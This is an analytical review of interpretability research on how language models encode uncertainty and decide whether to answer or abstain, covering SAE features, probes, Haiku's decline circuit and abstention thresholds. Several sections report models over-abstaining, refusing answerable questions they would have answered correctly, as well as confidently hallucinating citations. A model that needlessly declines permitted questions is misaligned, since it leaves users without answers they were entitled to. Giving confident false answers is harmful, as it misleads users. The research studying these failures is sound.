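A large t is evidence that a difference exists, but the difference may be small. If a latent's average activation is 0.2 standard deviations higher on wrong answers than on right ones, t is about 1.4 with 100 answers of each kind and about 14 with 10,000 of each kind. Even with the larger sample, the AUROC is only about 0.56 if the activations follow bell curves. Checking the chosen latent on new questions, as Ferrando and colleagues did, is therefore important.

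In Gemma 2B, an older model than Gemma 2 2B, the best latent at layer 13 of 18 separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. On ordinary web text, the latent activates on passages about undisclosed or unestablished facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation, a patient whose condition the hospital has not released, and a game whose platforms are "TBA". This makes it easier to interpret than an arbitrary direction that predicts errors. Ferrando and colleagues found similar latents in Gemma 2 9B.

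Like the probes on whole questions, the latent could still be responding to the kind of question, since a film's running time is probably harder to recall than its director. Choosing a latent that works for films, cities and songs does not rule this out, because each type has easy and hard attributes. An AUROC also does not show whether the latent tracks uncertainty, error or both, since the model may have been uncertain about most of the answers it got wrong.

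### Separating confidence from correctness

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tried to separate uncertainty from correctness in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so the entropy of an answer can be calculated directly from the probabilities of the four letters. They called the quarter of answers with the lowest entropy confident and the quarter with the highest entropy uncertain, and set aside the middle half.

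They then looked for SAE features (latents) related to uncertainty by comparing uncertain right answers with confident right ones, so that correctness was the same in both groups. For incorrectness, they compared confident wrong answers with confident right ones. They counted a feature as related to uncertainty or incorrectness if it was more active in the uncertain or wrong group, respectively, and a rank test gave p < 0.05.

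| Feature group | More active on | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | uncertain right answers | 700 | 7,766 |
| Incorrectness only | confident wrong answers | 255 | 3,778 |
| Both | each of the above | 102 | 934 |

The strongest uncertainty features differed between the groups by more than six standard deviations. No feature in the other two groups reached 0.8 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71 for bell-shaped activations. Some of this contrast is unsurprising, because the model computes its answer probabilities, and so their entropy, from the final state at the same position, whereas correctness also depends on the answer key.

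To see what the features do, Patel and colleagues set them to zero at the last token of the prompt, keeping the part of the state that the SAE fails to reconstruct. They first tested up to five features from each group in each layer, one at a time. They then took the features whose suppression reduced entropy without reducing accuracy, and suppressed them together on the held-out half of MMLU.

Suppressing the most damaging uncertainty feature in each model lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma. Llama's was in the last of its 32 layers, where an edit may simply disturb the choice of answer letter. Patel and colleagues' description of the group as "functionally essential" is too strong for many of the features. In Llama, 63 of the 160 tested passed the screening, and suppressing all 63 together lowered entropy by 0.38 nats with minimal change in accuracy.

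In Llama, 68% of the 137 incorrectness features tested caused almost no change in accuracy, and the average change was −0.03 points. In Gemma, 42% of the 195 tested caused no change, and the average was −0.01 points. Entropy hardly changed either.

The features for both being unsure and being wrong are the only group whose joint suppression clearly raised accuracy. The control suppressed the same number of random features per layer, after the same screening.

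| Model | Features suppressed | Accuracy | Average entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | none | 61.91% | 0.824 |
| Llama | random | 61.96% | 0.818 |
| Llama | 55 features for both | 63.01% | 0.205 |
| Gemma | none | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Gemma | random | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Gemma | 39 features for both | 67.85% | 0.278 |

Gemma's gain is about 14 questions out of 7,000, which would be within chance if 50 or more answers had changed. Llama's gain is about 77 questions, and it transferred to two other sets of questions, with gains of 0.81 and 0.70 points.

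Llama's entropy fell much more strikingly than its accuracy rose, and that fall is not obviously an improvement. If every question had the average entropy and the three less likely options shared the remaining probability equally, the probability of the most likely option would have risen from about 75% to about 96%, yet accuracy is still only 63%. The edit seems to have made the model much more confident while correcting very few of its errors, so the model is probably now confident in many wrong answers it was previously unsure about.

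Another result shows more directly that a model can become more certain while becoming less accurate. When Patel and colleagues chose features only for reducing entropy, suppressing them lowered Llama's entropy by 0.60 nats, almost as much as before, but accuracy fell by 10.8 points.

### Abstaining with three features

Features can help determine when a model should abstain even if suppressing them does little good. A classifier using just three of the features for both properties, all from Llama's layer 18, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787. When the model answered only if the classifier gave at least a 60% chance of being right, accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, but the model answered only 53% of the questions. Offering "I don't know" as a fifth option raised accuracy only to 64%, with 91% of the questions answered.

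By these figures, the classifier withholds answers to 3,312 of the 7,021 questions. About 1,980 of those answers would have been wrong and about 1,330 right, so roughly 40% of its abstentions are over-abstentions.

The features also probably add no information beyond what is in the output. The entropy of the four options predicted correctness slightly better than the three features did, with an AUROC of 0.805, and would probably have allowed a similar trade-off. The practical advantage of the features is that they are available just over halfway through the network, before the model has finished computing its answer.

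Hidden states add something to other signals of whether an answer is right, but much less than their scores on their own suggest. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured the gain more carefully by adding a hidden-state probe to a strong predictor built from the question, the answer, the token scores and repeated samples. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the probe raised the AUROC by 0.029 in a Qwen model and 0.060 in a Llama model. The gain for Llama fell to 0.039 when the first predictor also used the full text of the response. In a task where the models had to recall catalogue identifiers, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, but there was little room for improvement, since the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen.

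### Are the incorrectness features inert?

The evidence is weak for Patel and colleagues' conclusion that the model has features that reliably track its errors but have no effect on its output. They describe these incorrectness features as "functionally inert."

The main problem is that these features may not track errors reliably. A classifier trained on them predicted correctness on new questions only slightly better than chance. The researchers also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests. For every 1,000 features unrelated to correctness, at least about 25 should pass a threshold of p < 0.05 in the required direction. Some of the 255 features in Llama are therefore probably chance findings, and suppressing a feature unrelated to errors should not change the error rate.

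Which features belong to the group also depends heavily on where one draws the line between confident and uncertain. When Patel and colleagues divided the answers at the median instead of using the top and bottom quarters, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features and 16.4% of Gemma's stayed in the group. Most of the others became features for both incorrectness and uncertainty. Patel and colleagues reply that the suppression tests used the stricter division, which gives the cleanest examples. But a feature enters this group partly because it showed no significant relation to uncertainty, which doesn't prove that there is none, since there may have been too few answers to detect it.

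Suppressing these features one at a time could miss the effect of any that do mark errors if several carry the same information, like the ten latents described earlier that together determine whether a model abstains. The averages could also hide small effects in opposite directions, since more than half of the features tested in Gemma changed accuracy at least slightly.

The task is a further limitation because the models had to choose one of four letters. If a feature normally leads a model to hedge, abstain or check its reasoning, it could not do so in this test. Removing a warning that an answer is wrong also does not supply the right one. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the features could matter in open-ended answers or under other interventions. They have shown that suppressing single features weakly associated with confident errors rarely changes which option these two models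 choose.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Kadavath and colleagues had trained models to predict their own success. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, used a similar method on ten fairly small open models to find out what such training teaches them. The multiple-choice questions covered arithmetic, medicine, science and other academic subjects. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

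Yax and colleagues define a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the right option. Its output consistency is

C = 1 − H / ln M

where M is the number of options. This is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one has all the probability. Suppose a model gives one of four options 91% and each of the others 3%. Its consistency is 0.71 whichever option is right, but its accuracy is 0.91 if it favours the right option and 0.03 if it favours a wrong one.

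For each model, researchers trained a small set of added weights and a linear probe to predict the original model's accuracy from the question and its options. They tested the predictions on topics that were not in the training data. Before training, the confidence that models stated in words had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. The trained probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. This comparison exaggerates the effect of training, because the form of the prediction also changed from stated confidence to a probe's output.

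On the academic and medical questions, the predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions on medical questions had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. They were much too high on many questions where the model firmly favoured a wrong option, and they never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a blind guess.

This is the expected result if the probe detects how settled an answer is but not whether it is right. Training minimises squared error, so such a probe does best by predicting the average accuracy of equally settled answers. If 80% of the answers in the 91% example are right, that average is about 0.73. The probe would predict this value for all of them, including the wrong ones, where the actual accuracy is 0.03.

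In arithmetic, the predictions for Qwen3.5-9B instead correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But the test questions were easy multiplications, and the training data included easy additions and harder multiplications, so the training and test questions were much more alike than questions about ophthalmology and surgery. When Yax and colleagues tested the models trained on arithmetic on academic or medical questions, the predictions followed consistency again. Across all the test questions, predictions were closer to accuracy when a question resembled the training data and closer to consistency when it did not, though the relationship was moderate (a correlation of 0.49).

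The models also learned to track consistency early in training. They learned to track accuracy later, and outside arithmetic this ability was largely confined to the training questions. The models seem to have learned a general signal of how settled an answer is, and then something like a record of which kinds of question they get right.

Yax and colleagues retrained the models with the probe in the middle of the network, to check whether it had simply been reading consistency from the end, where the model is about to turn its state into probabilities. The correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, and accuracy's advantage over consistency on arithmetic almost disappeared, but the predictions still followed consistency on the other subjects. This makes a simple leak from the output unlikely. As with P(IK), though, it doesn't show that the models had such a signal before training.

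### How much of this is self-knowledge?

Yax and colleagues compare tracking consistency to first-person knowledge and tracking accuracy to third-person knowledge, the kind an observer could gain by watching which questions a model gets right. The comparison is useful, but the added weights leave the trained network unable to answer questions. It is a modified copy that predicts how the original would do, which is not quite the same as a model reporting on itself.

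Kadavath and colleagues' earlier comparison of two models suggested that a model's predictions of its own correctness depend mostly on how hard a question is for any model. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own correctness and each other's. Qwen was better than Llama at predicting both models' correctness, so the stronger model had the advantage, rather than the model predicting its own answers.

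A small private advantage could be hard to see in such a test, because models tend to fail on the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* reports that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. On the remaining questions, a probe on a model's own states did better than a probe on another model's, but it closed only about 5% of the gap to a perfect AUROC. In maths there was no advantage. This fits the idea that a model's private information is mostly about which facts it has stored.

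It is reasonable to say that models can have, or learn, some knowledge of how settled their own answers are. This doesn't amount to knowing whether they are right, since a firmly held false answer can produce the same signal as a true one. Yax and colleagues seem too pessimistic in suggesting that such errors may not be detectable from inside the model at all. Tan and colleagues' probes detected self-consistent errors at well above chance, even on a dataset the probes had not been trained on, although some of this success may come from recognising difficult kinds of question.

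Tan and colleagues detected self-consistent errors better by also giving the answer to a second model and probing that model's internal states. For Llama 3.1 8B's answers to science questions, adding a probe on Qwen2.5-14B raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. Different models often make different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

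## How a model comes to answer or decline

A signal that an answer is doubtful has no effect unless some later part of the model turns it into "I don't know". Two groups have tried to trace how this happens. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default and answers only when something inhibits that default. In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported that ten smaller open models build up a preference for answering in their earlier layers and correct it late, often not enough. The two accounts may be compatible, although they sound like opposites.

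### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trace a model's decisions by replacing its MLP sublayers with features that are easier to read. These features form a dictionary, similar to an SAE, trained to imitate the sublayers. They run a prompt through this replacement model and draw an attribution graph, which shows which features raised or lowered the score of a chosen output token, and which earlier features acted on those. The graph suggests a mechanism, which they test by amplifying or suppressing features.

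When a user asks Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologises and says it can't find a definitive record of him. Without the markers that format the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". So the model can still guess, but whether it does depends on how the prompt is formatted.

The graph for the first token of the apology contains two competing groups of features. One group relates to sports and pushes the model to name a sport. The other, which the researchers call "can't answer" features, pushes it towards the apology and has the stronger effect. The "can't answer" features are also active when the assistant questions a premise or states that it lacks information. They receive input directly from features that fire on almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, so the researchers describe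 them as on by default. "Unknown name" features strengthen the "can't answer" features further, and also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

When the model is asked what sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

The researchers also asked Haiku to name one paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team. Haiku declined through much the same circuit as for Batkin, and none of the "known answer" features were active. Batson has written papers, but the model apparently couldn't recall any.

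Haiku answered the same question about Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known researcher, with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were also active here, though more weakly. This is the researchers' main example of how the circuit can fail. The model recognises the name, which inhibits its tendency to decline, and it produces a plausible title.

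| Prompt | Normal response | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | declines | amplify "known answer" features | names a sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | basketball | suppress "known answer" features | sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | basketball | amplify "unknown name" features | does not decline |
| A paper by Batson | declines | amplify "known answer" features | hallucinates |
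| A paper by Karpathy | false citation | suppress "known answer" features | eventually declines |

Four of the five results fit the proposed circuit, and a simple calculation with made-up numbers shows why the exception might not count heavily against it. Let the activation of the "can't answer" features be

A = max(0, b + n − k)

where b is the constant input from the conversation, n the input from "unknown name" features and k the inhibition from recognition. Suppose that b is 2 and the model declines when A exceeds 2. For Batkin, n is 1 and k is 0, so A is 3 and the model declines. For Karpathy, n is 0.5 and k is 1.5, so A is 1 and the model answers. Removing the inhibition raises A to 2.5, and it declines. For Jordan, n is 0 and k is 4, so A is 0. Raising n to 1 changes nothing, because the inhibition is still larger than the other two inputs together. Removing the inhibition instead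 brings A to exactly 2, which might produce the wavering answers in the table.

A large enough n should make the model decline even for Jordan, but the researchers found that activating these features was apparently not enough. They report that interesting effects generally required interventions much stronger than the features' activations on the original prompts, and they conclude that they have captured only part of the mechanism. The unknown latent in Gemma also hardly affected abstention at ordinary values. Each of the four cases is a single prompt, so the results don't show how often the circuit works this way.

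Anthropic notes that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that understanding the circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human work. The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. If recognition in Haiku works partly by changing how much later tokens attend to a name, as Ferrando and colleagues suggested for Gemma, the graphs would probably not show it.

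Training a model to decline questions about names like Batkin's may do little to prevent false claims about people like Karpathy. Karpathy's false citation resembles the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied, such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago. They trained models to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep their correct answers to another 1,000. The models then declined only 28% of new questions that had produced associated errors. Replacing the unassociated errors in training with 1,000 associated ones raised this only to 33%. Cheang and colleagues think that the internal states behind associated errors vary too much from subject to subject for the models to learn a general pattern.

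### Measuring the preference for answering

Nguyen and colleagues study the same decision across thousands of questions, without trying to interpret individual features. They divide the vocabulary into 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "Cannot", and all the others. Just before the model writes its first token, they take the highest-scoring token of each kind and subtract:

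Δ = z(best answering token) − z(best abstaining token)

where z is the model's score for a token before it converts scores into probabilities. They call Δ the commit-abstain margin. A positive margin favours answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which makes the best answering token e^3.25, or about 26, times as likely as the best abstaining one. The sign of the margin agreed with what the models did in their full responses 97.6% of the time, so the first token is a good guide for these models.

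The ten models have 3 to 14 billion parameters and come from five families. The questions come from three datasets, and half of the questions from each are unanswerable. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are about things like unsolved problems and future events. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Those in MuSiQue require the model to combine several documents, one of which is missing.

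On average, the margin favoured answering on 27% of unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues call this unsupported commitment and present it as the problem to explain, but the opposite error is about as common in their results. The table averages the individual results of the ten models.

| Dataset | Margin favours answering an unanswerable question | Margin favours abstaining on an answerable question |
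|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 10% | 42% |
| All three | 27% | 29% |

Whether a model seems inclined to answer or to decline depends heavily on the questions. On MuSiQue, these models abstain far too readily. Llama 3.1 8B is an extreme case, as its margin favoured abstaining on 74% of the answerable questions and answering on under 2% of the unanswerable ones. On KUQ, the same model wrongly favoured abstaining on 29% of the answerable questions and answering on 35% of the unanswerable ones.

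### Finding the components behind the margin

Because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, the margin can also be written as a sum:

Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ

Each v is one component's contribution, and κ covers the few terms that don't come from attention heads or MLP sublayers. A component's contribution is the dot product of its output with the difference between the output-matrix vectors of the two competing tokens. The sum is exact only if the rescaling that the model applies to its final state is held fixed. A component that contributes +2 pushes the model 2 units towards answering on that question.

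Nguyen and colleagues look for the components that help distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. A large contribution isn't enough to identify them, since a component could contribute the same amount to both. They therefore give each candidate a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They train only the gates, keeping the model's weights fixed, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.

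They then continue the training in two separate runs, one with added pressure to open every gate and the other with added pressure to close every gate. If a component's gate stays closed despite the pressure to open, they label the component abstention-promoting. If the gate stays open despite the pressure to close, they label the component commitment-promoting. Components whose gates follow the pressure in both runs count as irrelevant. They repeat this from ten random starting points and keep only components that receive the same label at least eight times.

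The researchers call the remaining components the Commit-Abstain Circuit. It contains a median of 5.2% of a model's attention heads and MLP sublayers (range 2.0% to 11.8%). The researchers ran this test on only 72 to 87 candidates per model, which limits how large the circuit could be. But when they tested four times as many in three of the models, they found at most three more components. The circuit alone gives the same sign as the full margin on 88% of questions.

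The two labels are misleading, though, because they depend on whether a component's average contribution is larger on answerable or unanswerable questions, not on whether it pushes towards answering or abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a component that contributes +0.3 on answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes towards answering in both cases, but it is labelled "abstention-promoting" because closing its gate helps distinguish the two kinds of question.

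The reverse can also happen. A component that contributes nothing on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones would be a useful abstention signal, but the method labels it "commitment-promoting" because training keeps its gate open.

This may explain why ablating the commitment-promoting components made the models answer more, a result Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. The margin switched from abstaining to answering on 31.7% of questions and from answering to abstaining on only 3.4%. Its AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions fell by 0.17, compared with 0.069 when they removed the same number of random components. We should expect these results if the commitment-promoting components include the signals that make models abstain on unanswerable questions. Ablating the abstention-promoting components also led to more answering, with 17.1% of decisions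 switching that way and 7.8% the other way, but the AUROC fell by only 0.03.

### Does commitment come first?

Nguyen and colleagues also tracked the contributions through the layers on unanswerable questions, comparing those the models answered with those on which they abstained. In both groups, the contributions favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the network. They then turned sharply negative on the questions where the models abstained, while on the questions the models answered, the contributions kept rising until about 90% of the way through before also dropping. In the first 70% of layers, an average of 2.5 components promoted answering for every one that promoted abstention.

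Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as an early commitment that later layers fail to correct. But the early layers may only be preparing an answer in case the model gives one. Haiku's sports features push towards naming a sport even when the model declines to answer about Batkin. A positive margin halfway through the network might likewise mean only that the model has found a plausible next word, not that it has begun to decide whether to use it. The early contributions look alike whether or not the model goes on to abstain, which fits this second interpretation quite well.

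The difference in depth is also small in some models. On average, the abstention-promoting components came later than the commitment-promoting ones by 2% of the network's depth in Gemma 3 4B, 13% in Gemma 3 12B and 14% in Llama 3.1 8B, the three models with reported figures. The labels are uncertain here too, since some of the early "commitment-promoting" components may be early signals for abstention.

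### Amplifying the components

Tripling the output of either group moves the models' decisions in the direction the group's label suggests. The table gives average error rates on held-out questions.

| Components amplified | Answers an unanswerable question | Abstains on an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.296 | 0.320 |
| Abstention-promoting, ×3 | 0.197 | 0.415 |
| Commitment-promoting, ×3 | 0.418 | 0.210 |

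Amplifying the abstention-promoting components prevents a third of the unsupported answers but causes almost as many new over-abstentions. Because half of the questions are answerable, the overall error rate is the average of the unsupported-answer and over-abstention rates. It is 30.8% without amplification, 30.6% with the first kind of amplification and 31.4% with the second. The intervention changes how often the models answer without improving their choice of which questions to answer.

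Both ablating and tripling the commitment-promoting components make the models answer more often. This is odd, because components that only pushed the models to answer would have opposite effects in the two tests. Perhaps the group also includes components that help the models detect unanswerable questions, and removing these has a larger effect than removing the ones that push towards answering.

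With much stronger amplification, by a factor of 10, the commitment-promoting components lower over-abstention to about 6%, but the abstention-promoting components lower unsupported answers only to about 26%. Multiplying the abstention-promoting components by 1,000 does little more in most models. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the signals for abstaining are too weak to overcome the commitment on their own. They explain that later layers rescale the state, so at such strengths the amplified output dominates everything else and the test measures the effect of that output alone.

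A simpler explanation for both results is that the model no longer works properly. It may produce nonsense when its state consists almost entirely of one component's output. Only 17 tokens count as abstaining and every other token counts as answering, so a nonsensical first token would almost always count as an answer. Only tripling the components gives better evidence of how the model normally behaves, and there the two groups seem about equally strong.

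### A classifier that reads the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues got better results by reading the components instead of amplifying them. They trained a small neural network on the contributions of the circuit's components, and on summary statistics such as their mean, to estimate the probability that a question is answerable. The system abstains when that probability is too low. Across the ten models and three datasets, accuracy at deciding whether to answer rose from 69.2% to 81.4%, and over-abstention fell from 0.320 to 0.127.

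Unsupported answers fell much less than over-abstention did. Their rate went from 0.296 to about 0.245, calculated from the accuracy and the over-abstention rate. The classifier therefore mostly helps by letting models answer questions they would have needlessly declined, even though the paper is about why models hallucinate instead of abstaining. That is still useful, because over-abstention was the more common error on these questions.

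The circuit seems more informative than randomly chosen components, since the same kind of classifier trained on an equal number of random components reached only 69.4%, about the same as the margin. But HaMI, a competing detector that reads complete hidden states, reached about 79%, only about two points below the circuit classifier, which uses far fewer numbers.

Most of the improvement comes from KUQ, where accuracy rose by 22 points, compared with 8 on SQuAD 2.0 and 7 on MuSiQue. KUQ's unanswerable questions may be recognizable from their wording alone. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare their classifier with one given only the text of the question, so this is hard to rule out. The average gain was 6.9 points on two datasets not used to train the classifier, which suggests it learned something more general than the style of one dataset. The method also worked on two larger models,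 with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

One of their examples shows how the circuit can help and why the labels deserve some scepticism. A KUQ question asks whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B answered yes with a margin of 7.94. A single MLP sublayer in layer 19 contributed 8.27, so without it the margin would have slightly favoured abstaining. The classifier gave the question a 9% chance of being answerable, which agrees with KUQ's label of unanswerable. Yet "yes" is a sensible reply, and many people would prefer it to an abstention.

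### Do the two accounts conflict?

Both accounts could be true of the same model. Declining is Haiku's default in that its "can't answer" features are active unless something inhibits them. The open models commit early in that earlier layers contribute more to the commitment. A model could prepare a guess in its early layers, have a constant tendency to decline, and give the guess only if it recognises the subject. When Haiku is asked the Batkin question, some features push towards a sport, but the features that push towards declining outweigh them.

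Llama 3.2 3B is the best evidence that one model can fit both descriptions. Nguyen and colleagues found an especially clear case of the early pattern in this model, with no abstention-promoting components in the first 60% of its layers. But when Kazei tested the same model on questions about events after its training data ended, it abstained on 97.5% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Kazei therefore groups it with Claude as a model that declines by default.

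The two studies also involve different kinds of ignorance. Batkin is an unfamiliar name, while Nguyen and colleagues' unanswerable questions often concern familiar subjects, such as multiple sclerosis or an election to the Scottish Parliament. If Haiku's circuit works as the researchers propose, it should often fail on questions like these, because recognising the subject inhibits the tendency to decline whether or not the question has an answer. The Karpathy case is similar. Both accounts could therefore lead to the prediction that the model answers these questions when it shouldn't, although neither study tested Haiku on these datasets.

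However, models do seem to differ in how often they abstain. On PopQA, a set of questions about both popular and obscure subjects, Qwen3-1.7B abstained 1.7% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B 62.9%. On Kazei's questions, Qwen abstained on only 37% of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly. On 153 questions about obscure facts from before the cutoff, it gave 102 wrong answers and never abstained. Nearly all the post-cutoff questions name a year, so the model may abstain because the question contains a recent date and not because it lacks the fact.

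Kazei also pushed Qwen's internal state away from the refusal direction on 30 questions where it had abstained. A push 1.2 times as long as the state turned 77% of the responses into wrong answers, and a push 0.3 times as long as the state turned 53% into wrong answers. With either push, at least 28 of 30 originally correct answers stayed correct. Answering therefore seems to be Qwen's default when the signal for abstaining is removed. A search through 32,768 SAE features also found several that marked abstentions but none that marked made-up answers in general. Kazei concludes that when Qwen makes up an answer, it is attempting to answer as usual but lacks the fact. However, the SAE accounted for only about half of the variation in the states, so the search could have missed a feature that marks made-up answers.

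Kazei suggests that the default depends on how developers train a model after its initial training on text. The report on Llama 3 describes a stage that teaches the model to decline questions it had answered confidently and wrongly. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma don't describe a similar stage. Size doesn't explain the contrast well, since Nguyen and colleagues' models differ greatly even at similar sizes. But Llama and Qwen also differ in many other ways, so a proper test would apply different training to the same base model.

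It is less clear that Gemma 2 belongs with Claude, a grouping Kazei proposes based on Ferrando and colleagues' results. Gemma 2 2B abstained no more than five times in Kazei's runs on PopQA and TriviaQA, which is hard to reconcile with a strong default of declining. If recognition worked mainly by switching off a default, amplifying Gemma's "known" latent should also have reduced abstention by more than the slight amount Ferrando and colleagues found.

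Galeone and colleagues conclude instead that the separation between detecting and refusing arises during initial training, because in Gemma 2 2B the small cosine between their word-based directions for the two was the same before and after instruction training. However, this comparison shows only that instruction training hardly changed how the model represents those words at its output. It provides little evidence about whether instruction training connected recognizing a name to declining, which is what happened in Haiku if the researchers' account of that model is right.

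The behaviour of newer Claude models also makes it risky to extend the account of Haiku to them. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the release of Claude Fable 5, reports that the model scored highest for factual recall on AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge and hallucination, but ranked only 15th for how often it declines instead of giving a wrong answer. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 10 recalls more facts than one that answers 40 correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines 45. But the first model gives wrong answers to three quarters of the questions it can't answer correctly, compared with a quarter for the second.

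We can't tell from this ranking whether Fable 5 lacks Haiku's default or has it and overrides it more often. A model that has learned more will recognise more names, including many it knows little about, so errors like the one Haiku made about Karpathy could become more common. Fable 5's developers may also have trained it to answer more readily. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to trace the circuit in the newer model.

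Such work would also have to deal with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues measure the decision before the first token, and Kazei switched off Qwen's option to reason before answering. When a model writes out its reasoning first, its first token no longer commits it to answering or declining. It can recall a candidate answer, check it and change its decision several times, so the final decision may depend as much on what it has written as on the features that were active when it processed the question.

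## Confidence, spoken doubt and the choice to abstain

Two language models may be equally unsure of an answer, but one may guess while the other abstains. Nguyen and colleagues found that even models of similar size vary greatly in how readily they abstain. Those that abstain more readily may be less sure of their answers, or they may need to be surer before they give one.

Three quantities help separate these explanations. Computed confidence is the probability that a model gives to its answer, usually after a correction for overconfidence. Stated confidence is the rating the model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right. The threshold is the level of confidence at which the model switches from abstaining to answering. A model with accurate confidence estimates can still be useless if its threshold is so high that it hardly ever answers.

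In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models compare their confidence with a threshold. They made SimpleQA questions multiple-choice by having another model write three wrong answers to each, and used 1,000 of these questions in the main experiments. The study has four phases.

| Phase | Options | What the researchers changed |
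|---|---|---|
| 1 | four answers | nothing |
| 2 | four answers or abstaining | nothing |
| 3 | four answers or abstaining | the model's internal state, by steering |
| 4 | four answers or abstaining | the threshold stated in the prompt |

Phases 1, 2 and 4 tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Phase 3 tested only Gemma, because steering requires access to a model's internal state. The prompts called for a single number, which left no room for reasoning.

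### From confidence to abstention

Phase 1 supplies the computed confidence. If zᵢ is the model's score for option i, the confidence in its chosen answer is

c = max e^(zᵢ/τ) / Σ e^(zⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ corrects for overconfidence. The researchers chose τ using 1,000 other questions, so that confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible. For GPT-4o, it was 4.1. Suppose the chosen option scores 8.2 points above each of the other three. Without the correction, c would be 99.9%. Dividing the scores by 4.1 shrinks the lead to 2 points, and c falls to 71%.

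In Phase 2, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Every question did have a correct answer.

| Model | Right, Phase 1 | Right, Phase 2 | Wrong, Phase 2 | Abstained, Phase 2 | Confidence at which it abstains half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 38% |
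| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 68% |

DeepSeek and GPT-4o switched from abstaining to answering at about the same confidence, but DeepSeek abstained far more often, so its confidence must have been below that level on more questions. Gemma abstained least and switched at by far the lowest confidence. Abstention rates therefore seem to differ between models both because some are less confident and because some need more confidence to answer.

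All four models abstained too much. With the option to abstain, GPT-4o gave 33.7 fewer right answers per hundred questions and only 22.9 fewer wrong ones, which suggests that about 60% of its abstentions were on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. In the other models, the share was between half and two thirds. The cautious prompt probably explains much of this. Abstaining also raised accuracy on the remaining questions only slightly, from 64% to 69% in GPT-4o and from 55% to 57% in Gemma.

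To find the threshold, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic model to the Phase 2 decisions:

P(abstain) = 1/(1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁c + β₂d))

Here d is the difficulty score, the share of 20 runs with reshuffled options in which GPT-4o got the question right. For GPT-4o, the slope β₁ is −4.87 and the curve crosses 50% at a confidence of 77%. Leaving difficulty aside, this gives

P(abstain) = 1/(1 + e^(4.87(c − 0.77)))

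At a confidence of 0.5, the exponent is −1.31 and GPT-4o's probability of abstaining is 0.79. At 0.95, the exponent is 0.88 and the probability is still 0.29. Abstention therefore falls gradually as confidence rises, without a sharp cut-off.

However, the published coefficients give inconsistent values for the crossing. Those for the model with confidence alone put it at 56%, which would lower the two probabilities to 0.58 and 0.13. The slope is the same for both values, so the conclusion that GPT-4o abstains less when it is more confident holds either way.

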